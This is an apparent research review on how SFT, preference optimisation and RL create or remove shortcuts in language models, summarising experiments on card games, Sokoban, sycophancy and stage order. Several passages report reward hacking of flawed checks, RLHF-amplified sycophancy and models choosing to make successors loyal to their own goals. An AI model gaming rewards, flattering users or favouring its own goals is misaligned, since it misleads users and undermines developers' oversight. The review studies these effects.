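To prevent the habit, Yang and colleagues had another model judge whether each tool call was necessary and deducted half a point for every unnecessary one. Needless searches on maths problems with the cue fell to between 0.0% and 0.3%, with no loss of accuracy on maths. Training had included no maths problems with the cue, and the judge did not need information about it, so a developer could use this method without knowing what triggers the habit, provided that they can recognise the unwanted behaviour.

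The researchers appear to have trained with the new reward from the start, in separate runs. If so, they showed how to avoid the shortcut but not how to remove it from a model that already has it.

#### Features that are easy to detect

An older experiment gives another reason why reinforcement learning might favour one cue over another. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train GPT-2, a small model, to continue film reviews. One feature of the prompt determined whether the continuation should be positive or negative, and an irrelevant feature usually appeared with it. For example, the relevant feature might be a score above 6 out of 10, and the irrelevant one the word "review".

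The models relied more on whichever feature a simple classifier could detect more easily from GPT-2's internal activity. If the right feature was very easy to detect, the models learned to ignore the irrelevant one even when the training prompts included no counterexamples. In harder tasks, counterexamples had to make up 1%, 5% or 50% of the training prompts. Earlier work had found the same bias in supervised fine-tuning, so it is not specific to reinforcement learning. The bias suggests that developers may need more counterexamples for an obvious cue, such as a tag, than for a subtle one.

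### Errors in automatic checks

Reinforcement learning can also create a habit when an automatic check rewards wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors. Random errors mostly slow learning, because the model cannot predict them, but errors the model can trigger are much more harmful.

In one reviewed experiment, the check on an arithmetic task also accepted any answer containing the word "python". After training, the model's true accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when it was trained with a correct check. When the check accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A flaw that worked only half the time did not cause such damage, because exploiting it did not raise the reward enough.

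The damage in these experiments depended on how much the phrase raised the reward and how often the model used it before training. This suggests that SFT and reinforcement learning can produce a bad habit together. If SFT has made a phrase common and a check happens to reward it, the model will quickly learn to exploit the flaw during reinforcement learning, while a model that almost never uses the phrase may never do so. As the work on reward hacking showed, learning to exploit a check can also lead to broader misbehaviour.

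### Sycophancy and style in reward models

In RLHF, the reward model can learn the biases of the people or models that compared the answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty to work out when this increases sycophancy. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the SFT model agrees with a probability of $p$. RLHF changes that probability by

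$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}.$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the answers that agree with the user, $m_0$ is the same average over the answers that correct the user, and $Z = p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0$. Sycophancy rises if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

The bias in the comparisons makes agreeing answers more common, but the size of the rise depends on how often the SFT model already gave them. If $m_1$ is twice $m_0$, a model that agreed half the time will agree 67% of the time, but one that agreed 1% of the time will agree only 2% of the time. RLHF therefore has the largest effect, in percentage points, on prompts where the SFT model agreed about half the time.

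A reward model can score corrections higher on average and still increase sycophancy. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0.5, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10% score 3, for an average of 0.3. A model that agreed half the time before optimisation would agree slightly less often after weak optimisation ($\beta = 10$), but 64% of the time after stronger optimisation ($\beta = 1$), which gives much more weight to the few agreeing answers that score 3.

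To see how common such biases are, Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they had a model produce 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers that agreed had a higher average score.

They then sampled several new answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Sampling more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. Whether RLHF raises sycophancy overall therefore depends on the mix of prompts, which may help explain why the released models gave such varied results. In the one pair of checkpoints they compared, the PPO model was more sycophantic than the SFT model.

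Reward models can also favour style over substance. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained with GRPO against a reward model that scores individual reasoning steps. When researchers rephrased the trained model's answers, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that reward models often give longer answers higher scores even when they are no more helpful.

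### Irrelevant features in preference data

DPO has no separate reward model, but it can learn the same biases directly from its preference pairs. Moya and colleagues describe two ways this happens. The preferred answers may have more of an irrelevant feature on average, or the feature may vary with real quality. In the second case, judges might care only about completeness, but if more complete answers tend to be longer, DPO can learn to favour length as well. More pairs from the same source would not solve either problem, because they would contain the same pattern.

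In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared how SFT, DPO and KTO respond to such patterns. KTO is a relative of DPO that learns from individual answers labelled good or bad. The researchers used each method to train instruction-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, with an irrelevant or misleading pattern affecting either 10% or 90% of the training data. The table shows accuracy on broader test data at the two levels, averaged over the three models.

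| Pattern in the good answers | SFT, 10% → 90% | DPO, 10% → 90% | KTO, 10% → 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: the result is always from 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Maths: certain common words appear | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Questions about a document: a date appears | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Questions about a document: the answer is always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

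Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO work better for maths and SFT for questions about documents. Those gaps were already present when only 10% of the data had the pattern, so they are weak evidence about resistance to shortcuts. The change in performance as that share rose from 10% to 90% is better evidence. It was usually small, but SFT had by far the largest drop, when nearly all its examples taught the model to reply "no answer".

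Differences in training may explain some of DPO's apparent robustness. SFT made three passes through the data at nearly seven times DPO's learning rate, while DPO made one pass, so DPO may have learned less overall. Accuracy also misses some shortcuts, since an answer with a needless date can still be correct. The experiment applied SFT and DPO separately rather than in sequence, so it shows which shortcuts each method can teach, but not what DPO does to a shortcut learned in SFT.

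#### Correcting the pairs with ties

Moya and colleagues reduce the problem by adding ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the irrelevant feature. Each answer in a tie is labelled as preferred half the time. If $m$ is the difference between the rewards that DPO implicitly assigns to the two answers, the average loss on a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big].$$

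This is lowest at $m = 0$, where DPO treats the answers as equal. A tie has no effect if $m$ is already zero, so the researchers first trained a model on the ordinary pairs and then selected the ties with the largest differences.

They tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with two artificial tasks. In one, the model recommended hotels, and irrelevant details such as the building's age usually favoured the better hotel. In the other, the safer of two answers usually contained more emojis. The test data reversed these patterns. The table shows accuracy after training new models on the original pairs and 500 ties.

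| Task | Ties chosen at random | Ties with the largest differences |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

The method depends on knowing which features are irrelevant, because someone has to construct answers that differ only in those features. That was easy for emojis but would be harder for a subtle quality such as tone.

Ties also leave inherited habits in place, just as balanced pairs in the party experiment left the models' existing preferences largely unchanged. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty on agreement that is similarly limited. It stops RLHF from raising sycophancy above the SFT level but does not reduce it below that level. To remove a habit learned in SFT, the pairs or the reward would have to favour answers without it.

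## Does RL generalise better than supervised fine-tuning?

A model that relies on a shortcut often fails when the task changes. If reinforcement learning (RL) generalises better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it might also replace shortcuts with sounder methods. The belief that RL generalises better comes in large part from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). Later studies closed most or all of the gap by improving the SFT data. Almost none of this work tests whether RL can remove a shortcut the model has already learned in SFT.

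### A card game and a navigation task

Chu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts text and images, on two tasks and then tested it under changed rules. One task is a card game in which the model has to combine the values of four cards into a formula that equals 24. During training, the prompt always stated that jacks, queens and kings count as 10. In the test, it stated that they count as 11, 12 and 13. With an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, a correct answer is (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) = 24 under the training rule and 6 × (13 − 1) ÷ 3 = 24 under the test rule.

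In the navigation task, the model follows directions through real streets. It learned to turn using compass directions such as "north", but the test allowed only relative ones such as "left". Test inputs that differ systematically from the training inputs, as these do, are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

Chu and colleagues first trained a model with SFT. They then trained one copy with more SFT and another with PPO, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows the share of card-game hands solved and the share of correct navigation steps under the changed rules.

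| Task | Shared starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

In every row, SFT lowered performance more than RL raised it. The results are therefore stronger evidence that further SFT did harm than that RL taught a general skill.

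RL gained more when only the appearance of the task changed. After training on black cards, the RL model's score on red cards rose from 23.6% to 41.2%, while the SFT model's fell to 13.7%. After training in New York, the RL model's score on routes in cities around the world rose from 16.7% to 77.8%, while the SFT model's fell to 11.1%. That benchmark has only 18 routes, so the SFT model's decline is just one route, while the RL model's gain is eleven.

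The amount of SFT before RL mattered. Without any SFT, every RL run on the text card game failed, because the original model wrote long, unstructured answers that the reward program could not score properly. Chu and colleagues also ran RL on a navigation checkpoint that had received so much SFT that fewer than 1% of its steps were correct under the changed rule. RL did not restore its performance, and the model kept applying the training rule. This is the closest their study comes to testing whether RL removes a rule learned in SFT.

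Part of RL's advantage may come from teaching the model to revise its answers. In the card game, the model could make several attempts at each hand, with feedback after each one, and a hand counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. RL raised accuracy under the new rule by 5.99 points with ten attempts per hand, but by only 0.48 points with one. The ordinary SFT examples contained only a single correct answer. Adding examples with mistakes and feedback did not prevent SFT's decline, so their absence cannot fully explain it.

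*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical reason why RL might generalise better than SFT. It distinguishes between writing an answer and deciding whether to keep it. In this analysis, RL's reward for the final result affects both equally, whereas SFT sums the loss over every token, so long answers outweigh the short decisions between them. An SFT model may therefore learn to write "Let me recheck" without learning when to change its answer.

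### What RL restores after SFT

In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), Jin, Luan and colleagues repeated the card and navigation tasks in text and added a third, in which a model learns to find the rank of a matrix and then has to compute a determinant. They tested Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B throughout SFT, and in the card game they also started PPO from many checkpoints.

In the card game, accuracy under the new rule peaked early, at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 for Llama and 120 of 800 for Qwen. It then declined, which Jin and colleagues call OOD forgetting. A developer would have missed the decline by tracking only accuracy under the training rule, which kept rising, and loss on new problems like those in training, which kept falling. For Qwen, the peak came late in navigation (checkpoint 95 of 100) and the matrix task (650 of 800).

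RL from later SFT checkpoints recovered lost accuracy under the new rule but slightly reduced accuracy under the training rule, and it never exceeded the best SFT checkpoint. Jin and colleagues conclude that RL restores an ability that SFT had damaged rather than creating a better one.

That best checkpoint is a demanding standard because finding it requires testing on the changed task. The scores are also noisy. Llama solved 17.5% of the hands at checkpoint 140 and 15.0% at checkpoint 150, a difference of six hands out of 234. Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the peak, so if RL fails to exceed it, that is only weak evidence that RL adds nothing new.

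For Llama, RL helped only if it started after about checkpoint 420 and before about 1,100 or 1,200. Within that range, the SFT model solved roughly 40–80% of problems under the training rule. Jin and colleagues argue that PPO needs a reasonable balance of successes and failures to learn from. When RL started too early, the model rarely succeeded, and its reward sometimes rose without it solving more problems. After too much SFT, RL could no longer restore what the model had lost, and they suggest that its answers had become too uniform. Qwen had a similar upper limit, at checkpoint 800.

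They also explain why RL might help within these limits. Many hands have several correct formulas, but SFT raises the probability of only the one in the data and lowers the probability of the other correct ones. RL rewards any formula that works. If this is right, RL should have a smaller advantage on tasks with only one acceptable answer.

### Instructions that never change

In Chu and colleagues' training data, the instruction about face cards was the same in every example, so a model could ignore it and still fit the data perfectly. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this explains SFT's failure.

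They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. During training, the commands were always "up", "down", "left" and "right". In one test, they changed the prompt so that the commands were the numbers 1 to 4. After SFT on answers without reasoning, the success rates of both their Qwen and Llama models fell to zero on this test.

Lin and colleagues checked directly for a shortcut by building a "fake" version of the test, which could show whether the models had lost the skill or were ignoring the instruction. The prompt still asked for numbers, but the program accepted only the old word commands. Qwen now solved 93% of the puzzles and Llama 90%. The models could still solve the puzzles, but the familiar layout led them to use the old commands whatever the prompt requested.

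Llama showed the same problem in the card game, where it solved 68% of the hands in the fake version. Qwen solved only 1% of those, and still solved about a quarter of the hands when face cards counted as 5 or 7. So a fixed instruction does not always produce the shortcut.

#### Varied prompts and worked reasoning

Lin and colleagues' remedy was to vary the instruction so that a model has to use it to fit the examples. For each Sokoban example, they drew four random words to serve as the commands and explained them in the prompt. In the card game, they varied the values of the face cards.

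They also tried SFT on examples with worked reasoning. To make these examples, they trained Qwen3-8B on each task with RL, sampled 16 answers to each problem and kept the correct ones. The table shows Qwen's success rates in Sokoban. The hardest puzzles have a larger grid and an extra box.

| Training | Usual commands | Numbered commands | Old words accepted instead of numbers | Hardest puzzles |
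|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 93% | 19% |
| SFT, varied commands | 91% | 89% | 0% | 9% |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 100% | 80% | 3% | 28% |
| SFT, both | 100% | 98% | 0% | 40% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 69% | 0% | 10% |

Varying the commands prevented the shortcut but did not help with harder puzzles. Training on worked reasoning did help with harder puzzles, and in Qwen it also nearly eliminated the shortcut. It was less reliable in Llama, which still solved 32% of the fake puzzles after SFT on reasoning with fixed commands, but none when the commands were also varied.

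The card game shows why failure under a changed rule can be hard to interpret. After SFT on varied rules without reasoning, Llama solved 64% of hands when face cards counted as 5 and 72% when they counted as 7. It solved only 6% when they counted as 11, 12 and 13, the rule Chu and colleagues used in their test. The training examples never contained numbers above 10, so a model could fail because it ignored the rule or because it could not handle the larger numbers. After training with both varied rules and worked reasoning, Llama solved 89%.

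SFT with both improvements beat RL on nearly every test, but the RL baseline was sometimes weak. After RL, Llama solved only 43% of even the ordinary Sokoban puzzles. RL also contributed to the SFT results, since an RL-trained model wrote the worked reasoning.

The RL model's zero in the fake test shows that it finished training without the shortcut, but not that RL removed it. RL started after only ten steps of SFT on worked reasoning, which were probably too few to establish the shortcut. Similarly, Lin and colleagues used varied prompts from the start of SFT, so they showed how to prevent the shortcut but did not test whether later training on varied prompts would remove it.

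### Who wrote the answers and how many there were

Comparisons of SFT and RL usually vary more than the training objective. The training answers may come from different models, and RL often uses many more answers. RL also learns from wrong answers, which developers normally leave out of SFT data. The two methods may also change the weights by different amounts.

Huan and colleagues found that RL on maths improved other kinds of reasoning more than SFT did. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later used the same approach in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 17,391 maths problems, varying the source, number and correctness of the answers, and tested it on twelve benchmarks covering subjects such as science, planning and everyday reasoning.

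Hou and colleagues first confirmed RL's advantage over SFT. GRPO raised the average score on the twelve benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8, although the model trained only on maths. SFT on one correct answer per problem raised the average to 34.9 when Qwen3-14B wrote the answers and to 38.7 when the GRPO-trained model wrote them. The best mixture of the two models' answers at this size took 70% from the GRPO-trained model and raised the average to 40.1.

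However, GRPO had sampled eight answers to each problem, not one. To match this, Hou and colleagues built SFT datasets of about 138,000 answers. These included as many correct answers as GRPO had found during training (39,623), plus 98,641 wrong ones.

| Source of the SFT answers | Score with one correct answer per problem | Score with as many answers as GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
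| GRPO-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% GRPO-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

With the larger datasets, SFT on the GRPO-trained model's answers matched GRPO. The best mixture scored 0.6 points higher than GRPO, but each score has a standard error of about 0.4, and Hou and colleagues did not repeat the training runs. These results are better evidence that SFT can transfer as well as GRPO than that it can transfer better. In a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was half and half, and it scored 42.6 compared with 42.5 for GRPO.

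The source of the answers mattered as much as their number, since training on Qwen3-14B's answers led to much less improvement, even with the larger dataset. Scores fell when Hou and colleagues used fewer different answers and repeated them to keep the computation the same, so the number of different answers mattered more than the amount of training.

These results show that the SFT objective can pass on this broader ability if the examples contain it. They don't show that developers can skip RL. The GRPO-trained model wrote all or most of the answers in the best datasets for Qwen2.5-7B, so SFT was copying behaviour that RL had already produced.

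#### Wrong answers as examples

About 71% of the answers in the larger datasets were wrong, and SFT trained the model to imitate them in full. The wrong answers apparently helped, because SFT on the correct answers alone scored slightly below GRPO. A likely reason is that many of them contained useful reasoning before the final mistake. Hou and colleagues used two models to check a sample. Qwen3-32B rated the intermediate steps entirely or mostly correct in 91% of cases, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct did so in 82%.

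Unlike SFT, GRPO makes wrong answers less likely, so matching the number of answers does not give the two methods the same information. If a wrong answer uses a shortcut, SFT on that answer would strengthen the shortcut, while GRPO would weaken it if other answers in the group did better.

#### Answers that the test could not score

Differences in answer format may also inflate the gap between SFT and RL. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question, the GRPO-trained model scored 45.7%. The model trained on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem scored 1.1%, far below the 10% that random guessing would give, so it probably often failed to give an answer the scoring program could read.

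The same thing happened on MMLU-Pro+, a related test. Together, these two benchmarks account for about 70% of the difference between the models' average scores across all twelve. GRPO may have preserved or taught a usable answer format more than it improved general reasoning.

### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues suggest that larger datasets help because they include more of the unusual ways of solving problems. Qwen3-32B identified 138 methods in the answers, such as case analysis and proof by contradiction. Datasets from the GRPO-trained model covered 101 of them with one answer per problem and 132 with eight. A method counted as covered only if it appeared at least 100 times, which is more likely in a larger dataset.

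A more direct experiment filtered out SFT answers that used rare methods. The resulting model used those methods in 40 correct answers on MMLU-Pro, compared with 108 for a model trained with those answers included. This suggests that models carry unusual methods over from maths to other subjects.

#### The theorem

To explain the pattern, Hou and colleagues analyse a very small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It has a single attention layer, which determines how strongly each part of the prompt influences the output. A question can have many correct answers, each depending on a different clue. Training prompts contain many clues, so any of the answers is correct. Each test prompt contains only one, so only the matching answer is correct.

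In the SFT data, a given question usually appears with the same answer and only rarely with others. After one large update, both SFT and RL produce almost only correct answers to the training prompts. In RL, the reward is the same for every correct answer, so the model learns to use all the clues equally and also succeeds on the test. The SFT model succeeds if the answer needed in the test was common enough in the data. If that answer was very rare, the model gives it at most half the time.

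For a question with $K$ correct answers, "common enough" means at least $1/\log K$ of the data and "very rare" means at most $1/K$. The theorem describes what happens as $K$ becomes large, but with 100 answers these thresholds would be about 22% and 1%. At most four answers could each make up 22% of the data, so the theorem cannot guarantee that SFT will match RL across all methods. The guarantee also depends on the proportions of answers in the data. Drawing more answers from the same source can add methods that a small sample missed, but it leaves those proportions roughly unchanged.

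The RL result is also hard to apply to shortcuts because it assumes that the attention layer starts with no preference for any clue and that RL optimises the exact average reward without sampling answers. After SFT, a real model may already strongly prefer one clue and almost never sample the alternatives. The theorem therefore shows how RL can learn balanced behaviour from a neutral start, but not whether it can correct an imbalance learned in SFT.

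### How far training moves the model

With equal computation, SFT can train on more tokens than RL, because RL spends much of its computation on writing answers. By Chu and colleagues' own formula, SFT on the card game could train on about three times as many. If accuracy under a new rule declines late in SFT, as Jin and colleagues found, the extra training could reduce that accuracy. Both Lin and colleagues and Hou and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times as high for SFT as for RL.

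Lin and colleagues tried to reduce the harm by adding a penalty to SFT for moving the model away from the original. This helped with changed instructions, but less than varied prompts did, and it could slightly reduce performance on ordinary and harder problems. The result fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that models forget less when training changes their outputs less, but suggests that distance from the original model is not the main cause of this shortcut.

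Jin and colleagues examined the weights using singular value decomposition, which breaks a weight matrix into a set of directions and their strengths. The strengths hardly changed during SFT or RL, but the directions rotated. Putting the directions from the best SFT checkpoint back into the final SFT model largely restored its earlier performance, while putting back the strengths had almost no effect. In early experiments, penalising rotation of the strongest directions during SFT also reduced OOD forgetting.

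The test of the directions is less informative than it appears. The strengths hardly changed, so restoring the directions restores almost the entire earlier matrix, and we would expect the earlier behaviour to return. SFT and RL also produced nearly identical patterns of rotation in the example Jin and colleagues measured. The analysis therefore does not explain how RL repairs what SFT damaged.

### Generalising a rule and unlearning a shortcut

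A model can score higher under a new rule without losing its old habit. Suppose a model follows the new face-card rule in 30% of hands and the old rule, counting face cards as 10, in the rest. If it solves half the hands in which it follows the new rule and none of the others, it scores 15%. If RL improves its arithmetic so that it solves 70% of the hands in which it follows the new rule, its score rises to 21%, but it still uses the old rule just as often. The actual gains in the card game were smaller than in this invented example.

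Jin and colleagues recognise that rule-following and arithmetic can change separately. They report that between checkpoints 50 and 140, Llama got better at arithmetic but became more likely to count face cards as 10. Their error counts do not clearly support the claim about face cards, because invalid numbers fell from 20.6% of attempts at checkpoint 30 to 3.8% at checkpoint 140. A fake version of the test, like Lin and colleagues', would measure the old habit more directly.

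There is also little reason to expect the RL reward to remove this habit, because Chu and colleagues trained with only one rule in both SFT and RL. A model that always counted face cards as 10 could still earn full reward. The theory predicts that RL will leave a shortcut largely unchanged when it doesn't affect the reward. The heavily trained navigation model fits this prediction, since it kept the old rule after RL. The recovery from less extreme checkpoints might come from better arithmetic or be a side effect of training the same weights, and we can't tell which from the published scores.

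Hou and colleagues' twelve benchmarks are even less suited to finding shortcuts, because a model could improve on all of them and still answer household questions with code whenever they used formal words. Similarly, a model's recovery under GRPO after SFT on wrong maths solutions doesn't show whether it still uses shortcuts.

A better experiment would start with Lin and colleagues' answer-only Sokoban model, which used the old words in at least 93% of the fake puzzles. It would train one copy with RL on fixed commands and another on varied commands, then repeat the fake test on both. The shortcut should largely survive training on fixed commands, because the old words would always earn the reward. With varied commands, the reward would penalise the shortcut, but RL could remove it only if the model sometimes tried the new commands.

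## What the order of stages means for correcting unwanted behaviour

Two models can behave almost identically after SFT and still respond differently to the same preference optimisation or RL. The order of stages also matters, because a stage that helps one model can harm another with a different training history. Most of the evidence is about useful behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests or solving maths problems, so conclusions about shortcuts are often inferred from it.

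### Different losses from the same training

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) started from an early checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, trained on about 49 billion tokens. They trained six copies of it, each on 500 million more tokens from a different source. Two of the sources were general web text. The other four were mathematical web pages, synthetic educational text, writing about norms and AI governance, and safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those drafts.

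All six copies then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, some of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. After SFT, the copies scored within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. Lu and colleagues next applied the same DPO to every copy, using 60,000 general preference pairs. They also ran GRPO on two of the copies, with a reward for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The table shows how far the refusal rates of those two copies fell, in percentage points.

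| Later stage | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| GRPO | 16.9 | 6.1 |

Both copies learned the divisor task about equally well (59.4% and 58.7% accuracy), so learning less does not explain why the safety copy kept its refusals. The effect also appeared in a second model, Pythia-1B, though its SFT checkpoints did not match as closely.

The safety text had to come last to protect refusal behaviour. On one of the three refusal benchmarks, a copy that saw web text and then safety text lost 34.8 points under DPO, while a copy that saw the same texts in the opposite order lost 50.7. Imitation of refusal phrases does not explain the protection, because the writing about norms contained more of these phrases than the safety text but gave no consistent protection.

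The protection shrank from about 9 points to 0.5 when Lu and colleagues added the same 500 million tokens to a checkpoint already trained on 4 trillion. If the effect depends on the share of training tokens, matching the original 1% would take about 40 billion tokens. The safety-trained copy also refused more harmless requests and scored about 0.9 points lower on general ability.

A test at the SFT checkpoint may not show how well a shortcut will survive the next stage. Two models that both write code for 60% of formal questions could respond quite differently to the same DPO run.

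GRPO on arithmetic reduced refusal by up to 16.9 points despite a KL penalty, although the theory suggested that on-policy training would largely preserve habits on prompts unlike those in training. Perhaps rewarding an answer to every prompt makes a model more likely to answer in general. Unrelated training could similarly weaken a shortcut as a side effect. But neither stage targeted refusal, so the experiment does not show whether earlier training affects how easily a reward can remove an unwanted habit.

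### Earlier training that survives or disappears

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying the text about AI in their training data. In one version, about 1% of the training data described AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two options, such as making a successor loyal to its developers or to the model's own goals. The extra text lowered the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. On topics that the extra text had not specifically targeted, the share fell from 40% to 6%.

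The difference between the models largely persisted after SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. With a system prompt instructing them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the extra text made misaligned choices 9% of the time, and the model with ordinary pretraining did so 34% of the time. Adding the text only in the last 1% of training before SFT worked nearly as well as adding it throughout. In a comparison of the two timings, the final rates were 15.2% for the late addition and 13.2% for text added throughout. The extra text lowered average scores on ability benchmarks by 2 to 4 points.

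The effect of early exposure to bad behaviour can reverse during post-training. Training on extra text about AI systems behaving badly raised a model's misaligned choices from 45% to 51% before post-training, but after SFT and DPO it was less misaligned than a model trained without the extra text. Tice and colleagues suggest that the exposure may make bad behaviour easier to target in post-training.

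Tice and colleagues' models already differed before SFT, whereas Lu and colleagues' models matched after it. The difference could therefore have survived because of a better starting point, greater resistance to change or both. Tice and colleagues did not test RLVR, and a choice between two written options is weak evidence of what an agent would do.

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports a tougher test. Midtraining is further training on documents between pretraining and post-training. The researchers wrote documents about an invented world in which AI dispatchers assign trading crews to voyages. The dispatchers have one of two motives: some follow a charter that ignores cost, while others choose the cheapest crew.

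Researchers midtrained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about one of two motives, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. Finally, they tested it on cases where the motives conflicted.

| Midtraining | Followed its motive after ambiguous examples | Followed its motive when 2% of examples opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Cheapest crew | 92% | 46% |

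Just 164 clear examples had a stronger effect than millions of tokens of earlier documents. But in ordinary conversation, the two versions of the charter model endorsed the charter about equally often, so asking a model about its principles would not have revealed the change.

Baines and colleagues also replaced the last round of SFT with GRPO on ambiguous cases, using Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Compared with a control model, charter midtraining raised charter choices by 34% after SFT but by only 8% after GRPO without written reasoning. After that GRPO, all the models leaned slightly towards the cheapest crew. With written reasoning, charter midtraining had a moderate effect before GRPO, and this effect declined slightly over 256 training steps. The model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning but then chose the cheapest crew.

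Either motive could earn the full reward, so GRPO did not directly select for one over the other. But GRPO replaced SFT instead of following it, so the experiment does not show that RL erased a motive that SFT had brought out. RL may just have failed to bring the motive out. Most of the results also come from a single training run per condition.

Evidence from AI companies is mixed. According to Baines and colleagues, Anthropic researchers found that training models on documents about the company's constitution for them had some benefits that persisted through RL. OpenAI researchers, however, found that midtraining effects tended to disappear during post-training for reasoning.

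### Distillation before and after reinforcement learning

The order of DPO and GRPO affected how well training could reverse planted political preferences, and the order of distillation and RL has a large effect on maths and science performance. In *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) prepared Qwen3-4B-Base in different ways, then trained it with on-policy distillation, in which a teacher gives feedback on the student's own answers. The teacher was Qwen3-14B. The table shows average accuracy on seven maths and science benchmarks.

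| Preparation of the student | Highest accuracy | Accuracy at the end of distillation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.6% | 29.2% |
| Brief SFT on the teacher's correct answers | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| RLVR | 38.5% (before distillation) | 28.4% |

The RL-trained student started within 3.6 points of its teacher's accuracy and then lost about ten points. Its answer probabilities moved closer to the teacher's as its accuracy fell, so closer imitation did not guarantee better answers. Acikgoz and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on how well the teacher's feedback fits the way the student currently answers, and that RLVR had made this fit worse.

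Applying RLVR to the teacher worked much better. Students that learned from an RL-trained teacher reached 42.2% with no preparation and 43.8% with brief SFT.

The researchers then compared distillation and SFT as preparation for RLVR. The students began RLVR with similar accuracy, but after 260 steps the distilled students reached 38.5–43.1% and the SFT students 33.4–36.8%. The best result came from stopping distillation after 50 steps, when accuracy peaked. The ranges span different checkpoints, not repeated runs, and the main comparison used one student and one teacher.

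On-policy distillation might therefore usefully replace some SFT, but it could also introduce new shortcuts. If the teacher writes code for formal questions, the student will learn to do the same from the teacher's targets. Distillation after a correction could restore a shortcut that the teacher still has, or weaken one that the teacher lacks. These are inferences, because Acikgoz and colleagues measured only accuracy.

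### Predicting results after reinforcement learning

If a high SFT score can be misleading, developers need another way to choose a checkpoint for RL. Kang and colleagues tested two alternatives. One is held-out loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts SFT examples it did not train on. The other is pass@64, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts.

They fitted each measure to the final maths scores of half their models, then used the fit to predict the scores of the other half. The table gives the coefficient of determination, where 1 means perfect prediction.

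| What varied in SFT | Model | Average SFT score | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.58 | | 0.92 |
| | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.73 | | 0.98 |

Held-out loss isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different datasets, because some datasets are harder to predict than others. Kang and colleagues suggest first discarding models with both a low score and a high held-out loss, then ranking the rest by pass@64. This requires at least 64 answers per problem (they used 256), which takes a lot of compute when answers are long, but far less than running RL on every candidate. They tested this only on maths and with GRPO.

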